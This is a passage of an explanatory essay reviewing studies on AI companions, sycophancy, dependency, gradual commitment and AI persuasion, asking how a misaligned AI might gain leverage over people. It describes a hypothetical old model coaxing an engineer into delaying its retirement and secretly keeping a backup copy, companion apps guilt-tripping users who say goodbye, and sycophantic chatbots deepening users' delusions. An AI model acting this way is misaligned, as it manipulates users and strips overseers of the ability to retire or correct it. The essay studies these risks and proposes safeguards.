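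Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games as a control. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, and they tended to be those who had wanted company most at the start.

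The largest of these trials came from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered an open model's internal workings to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version claimed to have feelings and life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and contact with friends and family. The estimate was precise enough that more than a very small harm is unlikely, at least compared with the colder versions.

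A few minutes a day for a month therefore doesn't seem to isolate the average person. That is far less exposure than living in a cult's centre or talking to a companion for hours every evening. Studies of longer use exist, but none randomly assigned it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the two links together were weak. A user whose involvement was one standard deviation (a typical difference between people) above average would score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being by this route. The study also measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so users may have turned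 to chatbots because they already spent little time with people.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection. The analysis was exploratory. Lonely people turning to chatbots probably explains a large part of the link between chatbot use and loneliness, though chatbots may also have a modest effect on loneliness.

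A smaller group may also be at greater risk than the average suggests. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who look to AI companions for emotional support. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suggest that such people might withdraw further because a chatbot never rejects anyone and has no needs of its own to accommodate. A socially anxious person may come to prefer it, and then has fewer chances to test ideas on other people. They acknowledge that the evidence for cause and effect is limited.

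beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a preregistered experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which the stranger helped more, even though the chatbot was highly supportive and the stranger had no special training in friendship. However, Fortune (2026) mentions that loneliness declined in a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot. If chatbots relieve loneliness only partly, lonely users still have a reason to look for human company.

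People could also lose friends if a chatbot takes their side in quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. People whose actions it endorsed felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with invented conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those whose actions the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose actions it had endorsed.

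The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A cult that wants a member to break with a critical parent might similarly encourage the member to see the parent as at fault. But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, since people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. The researchers also measured intentions after one conversation, and nobody knows how many friendships end because of flattering replies.

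### Losing independent voices without being alone

Most chatbot users still see their family and friends and read the news. An AI might not have to cut them off from these sources if the sources all came to repeat what it had told them. A minister might ask ten people whether an AI should run the tax system. One is an official who used the AI to summarise the file, another is a journalist who used it for research, and a third is a friend who asked it the same question. The minister seems to have heard ten independent opinions, but many of them came from the AI.

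Statisticians have a formula for how much such agreement is worth:

*effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of people and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if they are identical. If the ten people's errors are independent, the minister has ten independent opinions. If *r* is 0.5, the minister has the equivalent of only 1.8 independent opinions, and if *r* is 0.9, only 1.1. A group can therefore lose nearly all its independent judgment even if its members talk to one another every day.

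Mercier's town with a single newspaper has the same problem, but an AI could be a person's newspaper, adviser and diary at once. An assistant that keeps someone's notes could choose which of last year's doubts to bring up again, and it could do this with many people at once, which would be much harder for a cult leader. This form of isolation is still a hypothesis. The trials of companion chatbots measured loneliness and would not have detected it, because a minister who consulted the same AI as everybody else might be isolated in this way and still have a busy social life.

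Rival AI systems could restore some dissent. Asch's results suggest that even one might help a good deal, and that it wouldn't have to be right every time. But the rivals also tend to flatter users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers on Reddit posts in which, according to other users, the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. If three models made this mistake independently, all three would side with the poster only about 13 per cent of the time (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51), so a user who asked all three would usually get at least one dissenting answer. But their mistakes probably coincide more often than that, because developers train them on similar text and similar human ratings. They also all get the same one-sided story from the user.

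Rival AI systems should offer better protection against a lie that serves one AI's hidden goal. A second system has no particular reason to invent the same accusation against the minister's adviser, unless the two collude or one helped to train the other. But the minister has to consult it, and few people seek a second opinion on something they don't doubt. A standing rule that another supplier's system must review important advice would be more reliable than leaving the choice to the minister.

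The second system would also have to keep disagreeing when the user pushed back. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots give in too easily when a user challenges them. A system that objected and then apologised might help as little as Asch's partner who joined the majority. Human dissenters remain valuable for this reason, and because they may know things that nobody has told any AI.

### The cost of leaving

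Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who had studied communes, argued from the late 1990s that low recruitment rates like those Barker found don't prove that cults are weak, because the strong effect is on the minority who stay. In his account, a group uses its most intense methods on some existing members, not on strangers it wants to recruit. It aims to turn these members into what he called *deployable agents*, who carry out its wishes even when nobody is watching.

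The group achieves this by raising the *exit cost*, which is what a person would lose by leaving. Some of the loss is practical, as when a member has given away their savings and married within the group. Much of it is psychological, since a member who has rebuilt their identity around the group's beliefs may feel that nothing would be left of them outside. People can therefore be unhappy in a group and still stay. A high exit cost also lets the group demand more, because members will put up with almost anything they find less bad than leaving.

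Ordinary marriages and careers are hard to leave too, so difficulty leaving a group shows manipulation only if the group created it by deception or by exploiting people's weaknesses, which outsiders can find hard to establish. Selection can also mislead outsiders, who might take a falling rate of leaving as a sign that the group is gaining control over its members. Suppose half of a group's recruits are doubtful and half are keen, and that 50 per cent of the doubtful ones and 5 per cent of the keen ones leave each year. The overall rate of leaving would fall from about 28 per cent in the first year to 11 per cent in the fourth because most of the doubters had gone.

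The British research centre CREST takes a middle view. It describes exit costs as investments and sacrifices that build up over a "cult career", but notes that people can overcome even these. It also considers cases of coercive control rare compared with stories of mind control.

*Coercive control* is a pattern of domination in a relationship, and it shows how far one person can control another without physically confining them. The sociologist Evan Stark popularised the term, and England and Wales made such behaviour between partners or family members a crime in 2015. A controlling husband might let his wife go to work but read her messages, take her wages and sulk for days whenever she sees a friend. She could leave, but she would risk losing her home, her money and perhaps her children, and after years of criticism she may doubt that she could cope alone. The charity report *Coercive Control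 in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (Dave, Stein and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to cults.

Violence, or the fear of it, often enforces this control, and many victims are in most danger when they leave. These relationships are therefore weak evidence that affection alone could keep someone from leaving. Monitoring and control of money matter too, and a chatbot has no wages to withhold. It may, however, know a great deal about its user. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated their comfort with telling the AI personal things at about 68 out of 100, across all versions of the model. An AI could use such secrets for blackmail, but the threat would show the victim that the AI was dangerous.

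### How hard is it to leave a chatbot?

The same trial measured several signs of attachment. People who had a warmer version were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who had a colder one. They were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and the most effusive version put people off. This is a little worrying because ordinary models are moving towards moderate warmth. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

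People grew more attached to the AI over the month, while the extra enjoyment they got from warmer models faded. The warmer models were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Sadness at parting rose over the same month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who had a warmer model instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

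These signs are mild, and being sad at the end of a chat is very different from being unable to leave. Guingrich and Graziano's participants were free to stop or continue after their three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users after a year, and 108 of them, about 25 per cent, had stopped using the app. Barker's figures imply a similar rate of leaving for the Unification Church, 29 per cent a year. The true share for Character.AI may be higher, since people who had lost interest in the app were perhaps less likely to answer a survey about it.

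Some companies try to make leaving harder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had an AI pose as a user on six companion apps, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty, others hinted at a secret, and a few described the companion grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for well-being, produced no such replies, so companies can evidently avoid them.

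The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 American adults who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 98 seconds when the companion said it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, and for 42 seconds when it pleaded that it existed only for them. Curiosity and anger explained the extra time better than guilt or enjoyment did, and three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. In a later experiment, such tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, so an AI that used them to prolong conversations by a minute or so might lose its users.

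The sudden loss of a companion provokes much stronger reactions. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. A larger case followed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older and warmer model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, though that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

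This is the closest thing so far to people saving an AI from being switched off. Users' attachment to GPT-4o led to public action that changed OpenAI's decision. But there is no sign that GPT-4o was pursuing its own survival, and some users simply preferred its writing or had built their work around it. OpenAI also gave up very little by keeping paying customers happy, and nobody knows whether it would have restored a model it believed to be dangerous. The reprieve lasted about six months, which might be enough for an AI that needed only a delay, but further protests didn't prevent the final withdrawal.

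### From time spent to actions

Dependency doesn't by itself make people do what an AI asks, but there are several ways in which it might give the AI leverage.

An AI companion could threaten to withdraw, much as a cult can expel a member who disobeys. It could, for example, refuse to speak to a user until they signed a petition. Users would comply only if losing the companion seemed worse than doing what it asked. Most people wouldn't do much to keep it, because they can download another one. They may not even have to, since users who dislike a chatbot's behaviour can give it new instructions or start a new conversation, as Dohnány and colleagues point out. The threat would be more serious for somebody who had years of shared history with the companion and no close friends.

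People might also defer to an AI because they had stopped judging things for themselves, and here its usefulness may matter more than their affection for it. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw chatbots as intelligent changed their answers to general knowledge questions more, while seeing them as conscious predicted this less well. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, what people used the AI for affected their reliance on it more than its friendliness did. A measure of reliance that included acting on the AI's advice rose by less than 3 points with a warmer model, but by nearly 9 points when people discussed emotional matters instead of politics. An official who depended on a capable but impersonal assistant could be more useful to a misaligned AI than a lonely person who loved a charming one.

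Finally, people may defend an AI unprompted if they would miss it, as GPT-4o's users did. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious after a month with a warmer model. That belief may also make people more reluctant to switch an AI off, though the study did not test this.

None of these experiments shows that dependency leads people to make significant sacrifices for an AI. People who stayed for extra seconds after saying goodbye gave up only time, as did the 44 per cent of participants who chose to write a farewell at the end of the month-long trial. The letters in the sycophancy experiments are closer to action, but they followed a single conversation, which is too short for dependency to develop.

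A better test would randomly assign people to use either a companion designed to create attachment or an equally capable but impersonal assistant for several months. Each AI would then make the same request, in the same words, for something that required money or effort from the person and brought them no benefit, such as giving up part of their payment or keeping a harmless secret from a friend. If dependency gives an AI leverage, people with the companion should agree more often than people with the assistant, and more often than people who hear the request from a friendly AI they have never met. Without the second comparison, charm alone could explain the result. Another group could talk to a friend before deciding, which would show whether one dissenter is enough to remove the effect.

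Such an experiment would usually need about 700 people in each group to detect the difference if 10 per cent agreed to the impersonal assistant's request and 15 per cent to the companion's. That size is achievable, since Kirk and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people. The harder problem is ethical, because the researchers would have to make people dependent on purpose. Studying outages and staggered withdrawals of old models could partly avoid this problem. If a company removed a model from some users a month before others, for reasons unrelated to the users, researchers could compare how many in each group complained, cancelled their subscriptions or campaigned to get it back.

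## Gradual commitment

Few people would give up much for an AI that asked outright, but an AI might get the same result through a series of small requests. For example, an old model could ask the engineer assigned to retire it for one more week to finish a report. Later it could suggest that the engineer explain to a manager why the extra week made sense, then save a backup copy of the model, and eventually keep quiet about the copy. This is *gradual commitment*, a sequence of small steps, each of which makes the next easier to take or harder to refuse. Chinese captors in the Korean War did something similar when they started by seeking trivial concessions from prisoners.

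### Why small steps might work

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory of *self-perception*, people partly work out what they believe by noticing what they do. An engineer who has helped the model twice may conclude that they care what happens to it. People also like to appear consistent. The engineer would find it awkward to defend the delay to a manager and then argue the opposite a week later.

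*Sunk costs* are time, money or effort that somebody has already spent and cannot recover. They often affect what a person does next, though they shouldn't. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment in which randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets got a discount. People who had paid full price went to about 4.1 of the first five plays, and those with a discount went to about 3.3. The difference disappeared later in the season, so the effect of sunk costs may fade with time.

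A series of small steps may also have no obvious stopping point. If keeping the backup was acceptable on Monday, it is hard to say why it became wrong on Tuesday. Someone who faces a single large request, by contrast, can see everything it involves at once and ask a colleague about it.

But every step is also a chance to refuse. If 90 per cent of the people who reach each of ten steps agree to it, about 35 per cent complete all ten (0.9¹⁰). If 70 per cent agree each time, fewer than 3 per cent do. If 5 per cent would have agreed to the final request straight away, the small steps would help the AI in the first case but hurt it in the second. Small steps work only if agreeing to one makes people very likely to agree to the next.

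### Getting a foot in the door

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published experiments on whether a small request makes people more likely to accept a large one. They asked Californian housewives to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. About 22 per cent agreed, compared with about 53 per cent of women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

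In a second experiment, the large request was to put an ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. When this was the first request, 17 per cent of people agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed if they had earlier signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, an unrelated cause. This fits the self-perception explanation, because people who sign a petition may start to think of themselves as public-spirited.

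Later experiments on this *foot-in-the-door* technique found much smaller effects. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the available studies and found that nearly half showed no effect or the opposite effect. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If half the people in an experiment accept the large request, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 55 per cent of those who first got a small request accept it, compared with 45 per cent of the others.

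Jerry Burger's 1999 review helps to explain why the results vary. The technique works better when people carry out the first request and the second seems to continue it. It can backfire when the same person makes the second request immediately, perhaps because people feel exploited. Paying people for the first step also weakens the effect, because they can attribute their behaviour to the money. An AI assistant would nearly always be making both requests itself, but it could wait a few days between them and make each one look like part of a project the user already had.

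Most of these experiments had only two steps and involved helping harmless causes. They don't show whether the effect accumulates over 20 steps, or whether it would lead people towards something they would strongly object to.

### Milgram's shocks

In his experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. Whenever an actor posing as another volunteer gave a wrong answer, the real volunteer had to press the next of 30 switches on a machine, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and the last ones seemed dangerous. If volunteers hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue.

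In the first published version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 men went up to 450 volts. That is what would happen if about 98.6 per cent of those remaining agreed at each step. The gradual increase may have helped, because somebody who has just given 300 volts can hardly explain why 315 is unacceptable. But Milgram never ran a version that started with a severe shock, so his results can't show how much the small steps contributed. When he let volunteers choose the voltage themselves, 38 of 40 never went above 150, so the small steps didn't lead most people to severe shocks without someone pressing them to continue.

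In most versions where the volunteers could hear the actor, he first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. In one of these versions, 33 of 40 people continued past this point, and 26 of those 33 went on to the end. Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of several versions found that those who disobeyed were most likely to stop at 150 volts. People can evidently use a clear stopping point, so an AI would do better to avoid creating one. An employer could deliberately create one, for example by requiring approval from someone new each time staff postpone a model's retirement.

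Milgram also tested what happened when other people refused. He seated the volunteer beside two more actors, who posed as fellow teachers and quit at 150 and 210 volts. Only 4 of 40 volunteers then continued to 450 volts. If the refusals were spread evenly over the 30 steps, about 92.6 per cent of the remaining volunteers would agree at each step, instead of 98.6 per cent. A modest increase in resistance at each step can therefore stop most people before the end. When another person pressed the switches and the volunteer had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. An AI might get more help by giving each person a minor part in something harmful.

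Milgram thought that people obeyed because they had handed responsibility to an authority. The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants identified with the experimenter's cause, scientific progress. The experimenter had four scripted replies to people who hesitated, and the one most like an order ("You have no other choice") worked worst. In Burger's partial replication, nobody who heard that reply continued. Haslam and Reicher also found that obedience was higher in the versions that independent raters said encouraged people to identify with the experimenter instead of the victim.

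Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz later analysed recordings of interviews that took place immediately after the sessions. The obedient volunteers most often said they had continued because they didn't believe the other man was really being harmed. They may have been making excuses. But if many of them did think nobody was being hurt, an AI might only need to hide the combined effect of the steps, whereas on Haslam and Reicher's account it would first have to give people a cause they believed in.

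### When a prophecy fails

Gradual commitment would be more dangerous if people who had given up a lot for a belief kept it after it proved false. The classic evidence comes from a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said she received messages from outer space. Martin predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Some gave up jobs or possessions to prepare.

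The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group in secret. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they wrote that the most committed members kept their faith when no flood came, and began looking for converts. Festinger attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Someone who quit a job because they expected a flood can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the group's prayers prevented the flood.

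Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, gives a very different account, in which Martin recanted, the group broke up and its members stopped trying to recruit people. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* describes the evidence for this, including press reports from the time, notes by one of the original researchers and what became of the members later. In the paper's abstract, Kelly also accuses the researchers of faking psychic messages and interfering in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events. Even if some members did become more committed, the researchers may have caused it.

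Other researchers looked for the same pattern in other groups but generally failed to find it, according to Kelly, whom the science blog Skeptophilia quotes. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden, for example, studied members of a Pentecostal sect who spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The members kept their faith when they came out, but didn't try to convert anyone. After the world failed to end in 1844, most followers of the American preacher William Miller drifted away, but a minority founded what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Commitment can therefore survive disproof, but it often doesn't, and Martin's group is no longer good evidence that it does.

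SocraticGadfly (2025) notes in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* that not everybody thinks Kelly has overturned the theory of dissonance. The theory also rests on laboratory experiments, though these have had problems too. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards what they had written, but it made no difference whether they felt free to refuse, although the theory predicts it should. Getting people to put an argument in their own words thus seems to change their minds a little, for reasons that remain unclear.

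Beliefs that come from an AI can be easy to reverse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Chatbots told to promote the theory increased belief in it substantially, but a later correction undid the effect. These people had spent only one conversation on the theory and had given up nothing for it, so the experiments don't show how well a correction would work on somebody who had spent a year on it and lost friends over it.

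### How a user and a chatbot could convince each other

A chatbot might also deepen somebody's commitment without asking for anything. In the paper whose title, *Technological folie à deux*, refers to a delusion that two people share, Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop:

1. A user mentions a doubtful idea, such as a suspicion that colleagues are watching them.
2. The chatbot treats it as reasonable, because the people who rated its answers in training preferred agreement.
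3. The user, who like everyone gives more weight to evidence that supports what they already think, takes this as confirmation and returns with a stronger version.
4. The chatbot adapts to the conversation so far, which now contains the stronger version, and builds on it.

Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one". They expect the risk to be greatest for people whose mental health conditions already make it harder to test beliefs against reality, and they think it could grow as chatbots remember more about each user.

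How far such a loop goes depends on how much each round adds. Suppose that whenever a user becomes one point more confident, the chatbot's replies make them *r* points more confident still. The rises add up to:

*total rise in confidence = first rise ÷ (1 − r)*

If *r* is 0.5, a first rise of 10 points eventually grows to 20. If *r* is 0.9, it grows to 100. At 1 or above, confidence keeps growing until something else stops it. A sceptical friend who reduced *r* from 0.9 to 0.6 would limit the total rise to 25 points. Nobody has measured *r* in real users, and it would surely vary during a conversation. But the formula shows how the same chatbot could barely affect most people and make a few far more confident.

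Dohnány and colleagues reproduced the loop in simulations. Kartik Chandra and colleagues also simulated it in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) and found that even simulated users who weighed evidence ideally could become deluded. These simulations show that the loop is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens to people.

When a chatbot and a user keep agreeing, they strengthen whatever idea the user brought, whether it is a theory of physics or a grudge against a neighbour. A misaligned AI would also have to steer the user towards its own goals, perhaps by responding warmly to ideas that served them and coolly to the rest. That would be easiest with people who were already inclined towards those ideas, such as users who suspected that their chatbot was conscious and in danger.

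### Spiralism

Some users with that suspicion have already acted on it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched hundreds of accounts on Reddit and other sites to find out what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to have lost touch with reality. She unexpectedly found that many of the chatbots had taken on similar personas, which talked about spirals, awakening and consciousness. They encouraged users to do things that helped such personas spread, and the resulting movement became known as spiralism.

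Users posted "seeds", pieces of text that prompt another chatbot to adopt a similar persona. They also saved "spores", which describe a particular persona so that it can reappear later, possibly in another company's model. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the persona later organised a larger project in about 30 per cent of cases. Some users founded online communities or published manifestos, which could take a lot of work.

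Lopez thinks psychosis was the exception and that many cases were fairly harmless. Most users seemed hopeful and felt special for being early to a new era. Lopez suspects that this inflated sense of importance, which the AI had encouraged, motivated them as much as altruism did. That would fit Haslam and Reicher's view that people go furthest for a cause they identify with.

As a movement, though, spiralism achieved little, and its adherents seem to have found few readers apart from one another. Similarly, when Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, being talked into a conspiracy theory by the chatbot had little effect on what people wrote, although those it had talked out of one wrote noticeably more accurate posts. An AI might therefore persuade someone of a strange idea without getting them to spread it effectively.

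The 30 per cent figure is a share of only the cases that came to light, and people who run a public project are easier to find than people who talk to a persona in private. The share among all users who met such a persona is probably lower.

Spiralism also doesn't show that any AI planned to spread. If thousands of users share text from their chatbots, the text that best encourages copying will become common whether or not anything intended it to, as happens with chain letters. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, extends the comparison with parasites, which also spread without planning to, and explores what it would predict. The possibility of unplanned spread is only partly reassuring, because a persona that spread by selection could still lead people to protect it.

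### The chat logs of delusional users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines such conversations more closely. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people, containing 391,562 messages sent and received in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some of these people had answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had another AI label every message. When they checked a sample of 560 messages by hand, the AI's labels were right about 78 per cent of the time.

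More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5 per cent the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. These patterns are consistent with the feedback loop, but people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to send romantic messages.

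Some users went on to act on their beliefs. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the story's characters. Another tried to found a church. Several worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and invented rituals and coded messages to carry its memory from one conversation to the next. One user, who came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against AIs and that its employees had to die, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

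These cases show that long conversations with a chatbot can accompany extreme beliefs and serious actions. They can't show how often this happens, because people took part only if they had come to harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be more than half a million people, but many of them would have been ill without a chatbot.

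The logs also can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. That would require a comparison with similar people who used chatbots just as much and stayed well. If their chatbots flattered them equally often, flattery alone could not explain the difference. The huge number of messages came from just 19 people, and the researchers acknowledge that this sample is not representative. Moore, interviewed for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), said only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

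The sample also leaves out committed believers, since somebody who still thinks the chatbot is conscious has little reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Most of the surviving users had presumably changed their minds, so the logs may make these beliefs look easier to give up than they are.

In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) argue that such delusions are the visible extreme of something much more widespread. They worry less about single changes of opinion than about a slow drift in whom people trust and what they count as evidence. If they are right, ordinary users should also be drifting, though less far. Studies that randomly assign participants can test this prediction, unlike reports of selected cases.

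### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

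| | Change in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

If the covert effect kept building up at the same rate, it would take about 85 weeks to match the open conversation. With roughly 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error should be about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect of the covert arguments could therefore be zero or several times larger than the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be as large as that of the open conversation.

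Some of the open conversation's larger effect would probably have faded. In one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the open conversation would still have moved people about four times as far as eight weeks of covert argument.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that an AI could gradually persuade the public without anyone noticing. One likely reason for this result is that the covert chatbot, like any assistant trying not to be noticed, had to wait for its subject to come up.

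The experiment tested slow argument, however, and gradual commitment involves action. Nobody asked the participants to sign something in the first week, defend it to a friend in the third and give money in the sixth. Conversations with AI can affect what people do as well as what they think, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. To test whether small steps add anything, researchers could have an AI make the same large request of everyone, after a series of smaller requests for some people and after equally long conversations without requests for the others. The foot-in-the-door experiments suggest that the smaller requests would make a small difference, and Milgram's suggest that the difference would depend heavily on whether anyone else objected.

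Velez and colleagues' chatbot also argued against what people already thought, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the feedback loop, which might work much better on someone already inclined towards a belief. It wasn't designed to test emotional attachment either. A covert argument might be more persuasive from a companion the user loved, though warmth has had only modest effects on reliance in experiments so far.

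Finally, an economic policy matters little to most people from day to day. An engineer in charge of retiring a model would bring up its retirement far more often. But the engineer would also know far more about that subject than most voters know about economic policy, which should make bad arguments easier to spot. We can't tell from the eight-week result which of these differences would matter more.

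## Whether AI's success in persuasion experiments carries over to ordinary life

The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment changed hardly anyone's mind, but a single open conversation with an AI changed many people's minds. Most of the evidence that AI is a powerful persuader comes from open conversations with people who had agreed to take part in a study. A misaligned AI would usually have to influence people who hadn't agreed to anything similar.

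### AI against champion debaters

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far, four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with human or AI persuaders. They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't try several analyses and report only the most striking one.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, to show how much ratings change without persuasion.

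All the humans except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
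| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. Forty-three of them received eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

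The AI was clearly more persuasive than the champion debaters, but they still had about two-thirds of its effect. A government that could hire such debaters already had most of the AI's power to persuade any one listener. With AI, it could also talk to everybody, which it could never have hired enough debaters to do.

### Many claims, quickly

When the researchers limited the AI to writing at human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by about 12 points, but their ratings of how understood they felt fell by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness.

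The AI's lead seems to depend on the number of claims it makes, but Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims would help. Each claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so some other feature of long, fast replies may matter too.

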